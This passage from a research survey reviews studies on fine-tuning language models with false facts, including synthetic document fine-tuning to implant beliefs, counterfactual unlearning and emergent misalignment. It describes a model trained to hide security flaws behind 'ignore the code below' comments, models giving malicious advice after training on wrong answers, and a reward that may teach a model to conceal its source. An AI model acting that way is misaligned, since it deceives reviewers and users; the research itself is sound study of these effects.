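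The results for MEMIT on Llama 3 have the same problem. After 2,000 edits, the damage score fell from 31.9% to 18.5% for zsRE and from 89.5% to 51.6% for CounterFact, a relative drop of 42% in both cases. However, guessing would score close to zero on zsRE but 50% on CounterFact's neighborhood test, where the model chooses between two answers, so the CounterFact score had almost no room to fall further.

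RippleEdits allows a closer comparison because it uses the same six tests for true and false edits. Half of its 4,000 edits are true facts recently added to Wikidata, and the rest are false. GPT-2 XL retained about 57% of the unrelated facts about the subject after a true edit made with MEMIT, but only 36% after a false edit to a randomly chosen subject and 24% after a false edit to a popular one.

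Going by these figures, true updates may do less harm than false ones, but truth may not be the reason. The two groups of facts differed in their subjects and types. The recent facts were also mostly additions to what GPT-2 XL knew, whereas the researchers designed the false ones to replace existing answers. The gap could therefore come from whether a fact was new or contradicted what the model knew, a difference that Clemente and colleagues also tried to measure in GPT-2.

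The training loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, but a true update could still be easier if its answer starts out more probable or fits better with other things the model has learned. None of these experiments isolates the effect of truth. An experiment that did would have to replace known answers about the same kinds of subject with equal numbers of true and false ones, match their starting probabilities, and run the same tests on neighboring facts.

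## Can fine-tuning make a model believe a fact that contradicts what it knows?

The RippleEdits tests showed that an edited model can give the new answer to a direct question but fail to use it elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model can answer "450°F" when asked for the temperature just by reciting the claim. If it can also use the claim, it will set the temperature to 450°F when it writes a program for a smart oven, and allow for the extra heat when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.

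In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. This definition is useful because experiments can test whether a model meets it. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

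### Why plain statements may not be enough

*Co-occurrence Is Not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, NeurIPS 2024) distinguishes two things that a model can learn from a sentence. One is *co-occurrence*, meaning that two names tend to appear together, and the other is a factual association that the model can use in reasoning.

A model trained on the invented sentence "The capital of Velland is Orsk" can predict the last word by learning only that "Orsk" tends to follow "Velland". This lowers the training loss as much as learning how the two places are related. The word association is also enough to answer a direct question about the capital, but it may not be enough to say which country Orsk is the capital of, or to work out which river runs through Velland's capital. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on plain statements mostly taught models which words occur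 together, and that models reasoned better with new facts when the training text conveyed those facts indirectly.

### Describing a world in which the claim is true

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all take a chosen claim for granted. Wang and colleagues adapted it from earlier Anthropic research. They hoped to use it to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with harmless falsehoods, and to study how a misaligned model would act if it held a particular belief about its situation. The method has seven steps:

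1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting evidence and consequences. If gravity follows a different law, for example, the description can settle whether the year is still the same length.
2. They reduce the description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model suggests types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
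4. The language model turns each type into several specific ideas.
5. It writes several full documents from each idea.
6. It criticizes each document and revises it to make it more realistic and consistent.
7. The researchers mix the documents with ordinary web pages and fine-tune the target model on them, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) later added the web pages in the last step. Their paper, *Believe It or Not*, gives the most detailed evaluation of the method so far.

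Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly strengthened the model's belief. They then found that, because of a bug, the language model that wrote the first drafts had never received the description of the world, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

Slocum and colleagues found that models believed the claim much more strongly when the documents agreed with the description and stated the claim clearly. The documents' realism mattered far less, and it made no difference whether they attributed the claim to famous institutions, fictional ones or none at all.

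The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts barely affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved how well the model used the claim in other contexts. This fits the distinction between co-occurrence and association, since paraphrases of one description were enough for the model to recite the claim but not to use it.

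### Twenty-four false facts in four grades

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using LoRA to train a separate copy on each. The training data for each fact was 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, plus 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80.

They sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility. The first grade contains new facts about events after the model's training data ends. The facts in the other three grades contradict what the model knows. The last column shows the result of a strict test of the model's internal activity, explained below.

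| Grade | Example | Could a probe tell the implanted fact from true ones? |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, for every fact tested |
| Recent event within the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, for three of the five facts tested |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
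| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Yes |

For comparison, the researchers tried to implant the same facts in two other ways. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) and kept the most effective one. They also split each description into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit was designed to link a short subject to a short answer, but the descriptions were long narratives, so its poor results are weak evidence about how well it handles simple facts.

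### Using the claim in other tasks

The researchers used three kinds of prompts to measure how widely a model used each claim. Downstream tasks were practical requests, such as making a web page with a cake recipe. Causal implication questions were about a consequence of the claim but didn't mention the claim itself, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. *Fermi estimates* were rough calculations of a quantity that would differ if the claim were true. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false version of the world or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses.

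Both the prompted models and those trained on documents used the false claims in most of these tasks, although much less reliably when the claim was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them. A model trained on documents to accept a different law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. In another test, document-trained models gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their training documents were in English.

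The high scores for events that happened after the training data ends are partly misleading. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was often that the event had not happened. The original model already found many of these false versions more plausible than the true ones, so fine-tuning had little to change.

### Holding on to the claim under pressure

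The tests of use could not distinguish prompted models from models trained on documents, but challenging the models did. Slocum and colleagues told each model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. The model trained on documents still said the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly said voters had rejected it.

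In a second test, the researchers showed the model a passage containing the claim and asked what was false in it. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The models trained on documents usually kept their position, except on some of the egregious facts, and often tried to persuade Claude, while prompted models often conceded.

Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not consistently weaken implanted false beliefs. They implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched positions partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers point out that this may only mean developers have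 not yet trained models to question their own beliefs.

Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed description of the true facts, the models often abandoned the implanted claim. But the original model was about as ready to abandon the true facts when the search returned the false description. The result therefore probably reflects how much these models trust search results more than anything specific to implanted beliefs. It still matters in practice because a model with web access could soon come across the truth.

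A model fine-tuned on an egregiously false claim can use it in one context and reject it in another. Researchers trained a model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, under which doubling the distance between two objects would reduce the force to an eighth. Under the real inverse-square law, the force falls to a quarter. The model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticize a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

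Wang and colleagues had found the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their strictest test gave a model descriptions of both the true and the false world and asked which was more likely to be real. Scores were highest for events after the training data ended, lower for earlier events, and lowest for egregious falsehoods.

### What the claim looks like inside the model

A model might learn to act as if a claim were true while still representing it internally as false. To look for this, researchers use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it processes a statement. If *h* is the list of activity values at one layer, the probe calculates

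$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the probe separates true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe labelled the false version true and the true version false.

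By this standard, document training succeeded for most facts except the most egregiously false ones. Prompting also succeeded, even though prompted models tended to drop the claim as soon as someone challenged it, so passing this test is poor evidence that a belief will last.

The stricter test, shown in the table, was whether any probe could distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on statements about 59 of these topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The implanted true facts served as a control. Without them, the probe could have succeeded by detecting anything the model had learned from synthetic documents, whether true or false.

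Slocum and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic documents can implant plausible falsehoods that are hard to distinguish from real knowledge, but that claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world stay brittle and are represented differently inside the model. The difference in representation doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. One probe the researchers examined relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have been detecting this style.

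### Predicting which claims will take hold

The four grades are the researchers' own judgments. Slocum and colleagues also used the model, before training, to measure the plausibility of each of the 24 claims more directly. They had it rate each claim from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true). They also gave it multiple-choice questions that offered the true and false versions, and recorded the average log probability it assigned to the false one.

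They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict how strongly the model would hold each claim after training. The ratings predicted this rather poorly, while the log probabilities did much better, with an *r*² near 0.6 for most tests. Some of the log probabilities' success is unsurprising, since the model already preferred several of the false claims before training and only had to keep doing so.

Less plausible claims also required more training documents. Most facts took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, to instill, but belief in egregious facts kept increasing beyond that. For one egregious fact, the researchers replaced the 40,000 documents with repeated passes through 2,000, keeping the number of training steps the same. The model's belief rate on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%. The same change reduced belief in more plausible facts only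 slightly.

These results suggest that contradiction alone is not the main obstacle. The false story about Dustin Johnson contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, but fine-tuning readily instilled claims of this kind. Few other facts depend on which golf tour he joined. An inverse-cube law conflicts with much of what a model has learned about orbits, tides and physics, any of which can lead it back to the correct law. However, the egregious claims also had very low probabilities before fine-tuning, and Slocum and colleagues did not vary initial probability separately from the amount of conflicting knowledge.

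### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether training on fake documents still changes a model's beliefs when the model can recognize them as fake. They placed a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which details were untrue. The notices reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model could easily identify the documents as false when asked about them, but training on them still changed its answers.

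A warning did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations instead of documents and began each conversation with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction at the top of documents did not fully prevent belief.

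The training loss partly explains why the notices failed. A notice doesn't change the words that follow it, so the model can still lower its loss by learning to predict the claim. With an instruction to pretend, the model can also predict the same words by using its existing ability to play a role.

### Side effects of training on one subject

A model trained only on synthetic documents tends to bring up the implanted subject where it doesn't belong. One set of documents exaggerated the success of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on them mentioned Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy.

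Slocum and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing the synthetic documents with an equal number of web pages and putting a short marker before each synthetic document. They left the marker out of the loss calculation. The model could then learn to raise the subject only after the marker. With both changes, it still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model, but its belief in the claim was largely unaffected.

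Fine-tuning also leaves traces of its subject in the model's activity on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including 20 trained on false facts. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in activity over the first five tokens. They then translated this average difference into words, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false baking advice. Amplifying the difference and adding it to the model's activity made the model produce text resembling its fine-tuning documents.

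The researchers tested how much these traces reveal by giving them to an AI agent and asking it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases with the traces and five questions to the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no traces.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of *overfitting*, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. If every document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always favoring text about cakes. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned models' activity in the direction of the trace with the original model's activity. The models then did worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three did better on ordinary text.

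Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents greatly weakened the traces. With one web page for every synthetic document, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. But the web pages also weakened belief in the false facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B.

Training on a false claim may also change unrelated beliefs. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, probes on a 3-billion-parameter model detected changes in beliefs both related and unrelated to the implanted claim. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the unrelated beliefs were more stable, but the related ones didn't always update.

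### One model that accepts any claim in its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires new documents and a new training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training a single model to believe whatever claim appears in a marked field of its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts, with up to 500 documents for each. In training, each fact appeared in the field, followed by a document that took it for granted. They also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat claims in the field as false, and ordinary questions for which the field was empty or irrelevant.

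A response counted as showing belief only if it followed the claim and never mentioned the prompt as the source, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it. On simple questions about claims that were not in the training data, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase from 100 to 10,000 facts added about ten percentage points.

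The test claims came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. The rate on false claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, rose from about 16% with 100 training facts to about 60% with 4,000.

On claims that contradicted its pretrained knowledge, the model handled causal implications and Fermi estimates nearly as well as models trained separately on each claim. It did worse on claims about events after its training data, although these are usually the easier case. Sutradhar and Roger think that the model has no knowledge of such events, so it attributes the claim to the prompt. It also abandoned the claims more easily when a user disagreed.

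However, training on many facts at once had an advantage. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained on many facts kept most of this ability.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following a claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate further in several tests. But the reward matched the measure of belief so closely that the model may simply have learned not to name its source.

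To get evidence that didn't depend on the model's answers, they used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into the words it makes the model more likely to say. When the prompt contained a false claim, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared often in the original model. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true claims, both before and after the reinforcement learning.

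The approach may not extend easily to larger models. After training, Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of the claims, but the share of cases in which it did so without mentioning the prompt was at most 20%. Sutradhar and Roger also tried using the field to change whether a model behaved as though it was being tested, but in these first experiments it worked no better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

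### Is consistent behaviour the same as belief?

All the behavioural tests measure whether a model acts consistently with a claim, which it could do without believing the claim. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief*, which partly replicates the experiments by Wang and colleagues, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs that anyone could check. On this view, the main problem is to find good measures of the tendencies that matter.

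After fine-tuning, a model can act as if a claim were true while still recognizing it as false. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the code below", then instructed it to hide security flaws in the programs it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, as if to keep reviewers from looking. Yet when the researchers showed it the true and false descriptions side by side, it almost always recognized the claim as false.

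Supporters of the method can reply that pretending and believing produce different behaviour in hard enough tests. Slocum and colleagues tested this by instructing a model to pretend a claim was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions about as reliably as the models trained on documents. But it often returned to the truth when told to examine its own reasoning, or when the false answer would have caused real harm. In those situations, the models trained on documents kept to subtle falsehoods and false recent events much more often. They also had not simply rehearsed answers to a user's questions, because their training documents were not conversations.

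This reply is less convincing for models that understand how researchers test them. Slocum and colleagues began to address this by training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post in which Wang and colleagues describe the method. The model accepted implanted claims as readily as before. A more capable model might use such knowledge better, and the researchers don't claim their tests would detect this.

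For many practical purposes, whether a model internally represents a false fact as true matters less than whether it behaves as if the fact were true when needed. A developer who wants a model to give an attacker harmless but false instructions needs it to do so under pressure. Egregiously false facts remain difficult to instil by either standard. A model that solves problems with an inverse-cube law but rejects the law when asked to check it doesn't behave consistently enough to count as believing it, even by Wang and colleagues' definition.

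## Does training on false answers make a model say false things more widely?

Training a model on false answers can do two kinds of damage. The model may lose other facts, which is what most of the experiments so far have measured. It may also develop a tendency to state falsehoods, even on questions whose answers it has retained. Both produce wrong answers, so counting errors can't distinguish them. To detect the second, researchers also need evidence that the model has retained the right answer, such as a correct reply to the same question in a neutral setting.

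### Replacing true biographies with invented ones

*Unlearning* means making a model forget something, such as private details about a person. One approach, *counterfactual tuning*, trains the model on invented facts in place of the true ones. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with suppression, which makes the true text less probable, and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline to answer. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with 200 famous people as the unlearning targets.

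An unlearning method can easily remove its target by wrecking the whole model. To account for this, Ye and colleagues divide the accuracy lost on unrelated facts (Δ<sub>r</sub>) by the accuracy lost on the target (Δ<sub>f</sub>), and call the result the Retain Cost:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

Counterfactual tuning lowered Llama's accuracy more on unrelated facts (38.9 points) than on the targeted ones (29.9 points), for a Retain Cost of 1.30. *Gradient ascent*, which suppresses true passages by training the model to predict them worse, lowered accuracy by 12.8 points on unrelated facts and 45.5 points on the targets, for a Retain Cost of 0.28.

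Several of the other methods use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. NPO is a variant that needs only the response the model should avoid, and AltPO is a similar method that uses invented answers to questions.

| Method | Llama: accuracy on targets (92.3% before) | Llama: accuracy on unrelated facts (92.1% before) | Retain Cost, Llama | Retain Cost, Mistral |
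|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (suppression) | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO (suppression) | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO toward refusals | 45.2% | 68.9% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AltPO (invented answers) | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DPO toward invented passages | 36.8% | 41.0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual tuning on passages | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 | 1.60 |

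The three methods that use invented facts had the highest costs on both models, although AltPO came close to DPO toward refusals.

### False facts that contradict one another

Ye and colleagues attribute part of this damage to how researchers usually generate the invented passages. A language model writes each passage separately, so one may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. If the model being trained already gives the two cities equal probability, the Beijing passage raises Beijing's score and lowers London's by the same amount, and the London passage does the reverse. Each training step undoes the previous step's effect on these scores but still disturbs weights that the model uses for other facts.

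To look for such conflicts, the researchers computed the gradient *g* that each passage would produce, and compared the gradients in pairs:

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

A positive value means that a small step toward learning one passage also helps the model learn the other, and a negative value means that it hurts. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages about a person had a negative value, compared with nearly half of the pairs of invented passages.

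The researchers then listed the facts in a person's biography, such as birthplace, education and family, and had a language model replace them with false values that were consistent with each other. For example, someone born in Beijing was also born in China. They generated 500 passages from this false profile and replaced any that departed from it. Almost no pairs of gradients now conflicted, and the average cosine similarity rose to 0.694. Some of that agreement may arise because 500 passages based on one profile are bound to resemble each other.

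Training on consistent passages reduced Llama's accuracy on its targets to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% for inconsistent passages. Accuracy on unrelated facts was about 57% in both cases. Calculated with the original model's scores from the main experiment, the Retain Cost is about 0.80 for inconsistent passages and 0.65 for consistent ones, which is still more than twice that of gradient ascent.

Ye and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of passage. They conclude that even a small share of inconsistent passages spoils the result, because accuracy on the targets stayed near 50% until every passage was consistent. However, their cost measure suggests a more gradual improvement. With 90% consistent passages, the cost works out at about 0.69, because the model kept more of its unrelated knowledge.

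The conflicting gradients therefore come from false facts that contradict one another, since a consistent set of falsehoods largely avoids them. But removing the conflicts still left Llama about 35 points below its original accuracy on unrelated facts. Ye and colleagues don't report a run on an equal number of true passages, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from contradicting the model's knowledge and how much from training so heavily on one person.

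### Hallucination on unrelated subjects

Ye and colleagues also argue that counterfactual tuning makes models more prone to fabrication in general, which they call *hallucination spillover*. They tested for it with HaluEval, a set of general user questions and ChatGPT responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. "Hallucination" here means any fabricated content, whether or not the model could answer correctly before training. The table shows each model's score, with higher scores meaning less hallucination, and Mistral's accuracy on unrelated facts.

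| Method | Llama: HaluEval | Mistral: HaluEval | Mistral: unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.7% | 77.2% | 58.4% |
| NPO | 66.2% | 79.5% | 65.0% |
| Refusal training | 85.1% | 76.4% | 57.4% |
| DPO toward refusals | 91.8% | 71.5% | 68.4% |
| AltPO | 45.4% | 56.6% | 45.5% |
| DPO toward invented passages | 44.9% | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| Counterfactual tuning on passages | 38.2% | 70.6% | 59.0% |

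On Llama, the three methods that teach falsehoods lowered the score by 25 to 33 points, and suppression by about 5. Refusal training raised the score, but Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the test favors models that decline to answer.

The methods with the worst scores also destroyed the most unrelated knowledge, and a model that has lost an answer is more likely to invent one. Gradient ascent, refusal training and counterfactual tuning on passages can be roughly compared in Mistral, because all three left it with 57–59% accuracy on unrelated facts. Its HaluEval score was about six points lower after counterfactual tuning than after the other two. This is only weak evidence that counterfactual tuning adds a tendency to fabricate, since DPO toward refusals lowered the score almost as much without teaching any falsehoods. Ye and colleagues report no HaluEval result for the consistent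 passages, so contradictions among the false facts may also have contributed.

### Wrong answers from models that still know better

An earlier experiment shows more clearly that training on false answers can affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained copies of Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, on either the true or the false answers to 80% of the questions, and tested each copy on the rest. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate, so any effect on the test questions had to come from something more general than the facts in the training answers.

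Before training, Alpaca answered 39% of the test questions truthfully. The figure rose to 74% after training on true answers and fell to 10% after training on false ones. Training on false answers also lowered the share of truthful answers on a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, from 54% to 31%.

Part of that drop may not be due to the training answers being false. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on ordinary trivia questions with correct answers, its TruthfulQA score also fell, to 24%. Alpaca also gave untruthful answers to most of the questions before this training, so many of the false training answers probably matched what it would have said anyway.

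Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, used a test called MASK that comes closer to separating lost knowledge from dishonesty. MASK first presents a factual question in neutral terms and treats the answer as the model's belief. It then pressures the model to answer differently, for instance by having it reassure customers about a product that contains harmful substances. The second answer counts as dishonest only if it contradicts the neutral one.

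Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.3 for honesty on one part of the MASK test after training on wrong solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 56.9 after training on correct solutions. It scored 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice and 55.1 after training on correct advice. But on the part of MASK about spreading disinformation, the model scored higher for honesty after training on wrong mathematics solutions than after training on correct ones.

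Hu and colleagues also mixed small amounts of wrong medical advice into an ordinary instruction dataset. With 1% wrong advice, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score was 25% lower than before any fine-tuning, and Llama's was 8% lower. The models became less honest without any broad loss of knowledge. Llama scored 69.8% on the MMLU exam questions after training on the ordinary data alone, and between 69.5% and 70.2% with 5–20% wrong advice. But the trend was erratic. On a second test of deception, Llama did slightly better with 5% wrong advice than with none.

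### Wrong advice and malicious answers

Narrow training on wrong information sometimes changes much more than a model's accuracy. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being trained on insecure code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later found that training on incorrect information can have the same effect.

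The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. One subtly wrong answer explains a standard method for finding the maximum of a function, but wrongly adds that the solution is always the best one overall. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 open-ended prompts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

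Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any of the fields made the model misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. In a mixed dataset about health, making 25% of the answers subtly wrong was enough to cause misalignment.

The main score in this study measures malice, and a model can be malicious without being wrong about facts. On a wider set of prompts, the models trained on wrong advice gave more incorrect answers than the one trained on insecure code. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that hallucination rose after any fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Without a control trained on correct answers, an increase in false statements after training on falsehoods is therefore weak evidence that the falsehoods caused it.

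### Inferring who would say it

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, and a model predicts the next word better if it can work out which kind it is reading. Joshi and colleagues suggest that models group these writers into *personas*, some more truthful than others. If fine-tuning examples are false, the model may adapt by imitating a kind of speaker who says false things, and that speaker would be unreliable on other subjects too. In a simplified form, with *s* standing for the kind of speaker:

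$$P(\text{false answer}) = \sum_s P(\text{false answer} \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful speakers give false answers 1% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time, and that the model initially assigns a 95% probability to the speaker being careful. The chance of a false answer is then about 4%. After one false example, the probability that the speaker is careless rises from 5% to 76%, and the chance of a false answer to an unrelated question rises to 46%. Fine-tuning rewards the same shift without carrying out this calculation, because imitating a careless speaker lowers the loss on every false example, while memorizing a single false fact lowers it on only one.

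OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends predicting the effects of training by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. That person need not be malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. In conversations unrelated to birds, it then acted as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by describing the telegraph as a recent invention.

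This differs from the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues observed on unfamiliar questions, because a change of speaker could also affect responses to questions the model can answer.

Joshi and colleagues tested the idea by training small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation carried a label for its speaker, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. When the data included some speakers who were reliable on every operator, the model correctly predicted that another reliable speaker would use the true meaning of an operator it had never seen that speaker use. When reliability followed no such pattern, the model had no consistent basis for a prediction.

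Simple classifiers could read both answers from the model's internal activity whichever speaker the label named, with at least 92% accuracy for the true answer and at least 79% for the false one. The model still represented the true answer and was selecting between the two. But real text has no speaker labels, so the inference is harder for a large language model.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for personas in GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. One feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active after training on wrong advice. Adding this feature to the original model's activity produced malicious answers without any fine-tuning. Adding it also lowered the loss on every set of wrong answers and raised the loss on almost every set of correct ones, as the shortcut explanation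 predicts.

Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature did not make the model less accurate about facts, but strengthening a different feature, linked to sarcasm and satire, did. If GPT-4o was imitating a speaker when it got facts wrong, that speaker may have been more satirical than toxic.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, reports that training on bad advice also weakened features tied to the model's usual role as an assistant. Restoring the strongest of these features brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Restoring them added no new knowledge, so the models' bad behavior can't have come from missing knowledge.

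Evidence for a single internal switch between truth and falsehood is weaker. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained pairs of models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA and the other on incorrect answers. A classifier could use the models' activations to tell the two versions apart almost perfectly, and in four of the five models it worked nearly as well on MMLU questions. But its accuracy fell close to chance when Zolfaghari reworded the original questions, and shifting the activations in the direction the classifier had found did not reliably change what the models said.

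### When false examples do not spread

Some false examples, such as ordinary human mistakes, may not lead a model to imitate an unreliable speaker. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 5,039 poor human-written answers to mathematics questions. As long as the model stayed coherent, its misalignment score was below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. The wrong answers that did cause misalignment came from a model that the researchers had told to answer incorrectly, so those answers may have carried signs of intent that honest mistakes lack.

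The format of the examples also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to misaligned personas, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from these documents reliably made models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. Although the content wasn't mainly factual error, the result suggests that a model may treat an answer as an example of how it should behave, but a document as someone else's words.

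That could explain why implanting false beliefs through synthetic documents looks so different from teaching a model to lie. A model that was only imitating a liar should give true answers again when told to say what it actually believes. Models given that instruction still asserted most of the claims that Slocum and colleagues had implanted, so those claims look more like sincere mistakes than lies.

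A model can be sincerely mistaken about one subject and still be honest about others, but this test doesn't measure its honesty on other subjects. Document training can also affect more than the implanted claim, as Sutradhar and Roger's test of telling real things from fictional ones showed.

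## Why does learning some facts damage others?

A model can lose known facts even when every answer it trains on is true, so imitating an unreliable speaker can't explain all the damage. Kaplan and colleagues compared three other explanations, each of which predicts that a model will lose different facts.

| Explanation | Why known facts suffer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | The weights are nearly full, so new facts displace old ones | Losses affect all kinds of fact and grow with the number of new facts |
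| Learned guessing | Training rewards an answer to every question, so the model stops relying on what it knows | Any unknown facts do similar damage, whatever names they contain |
| Interference | An update for one subject also changes the answers for subjects that the network represents in a similar way | Losses fall mainly on facts about similar subjects |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Limited capacity is the easiest to check, because researchers have measured how much a model can store.

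### How many facts fit in a model?

Information theory measures storage in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among *N* equally likely options takes log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits.

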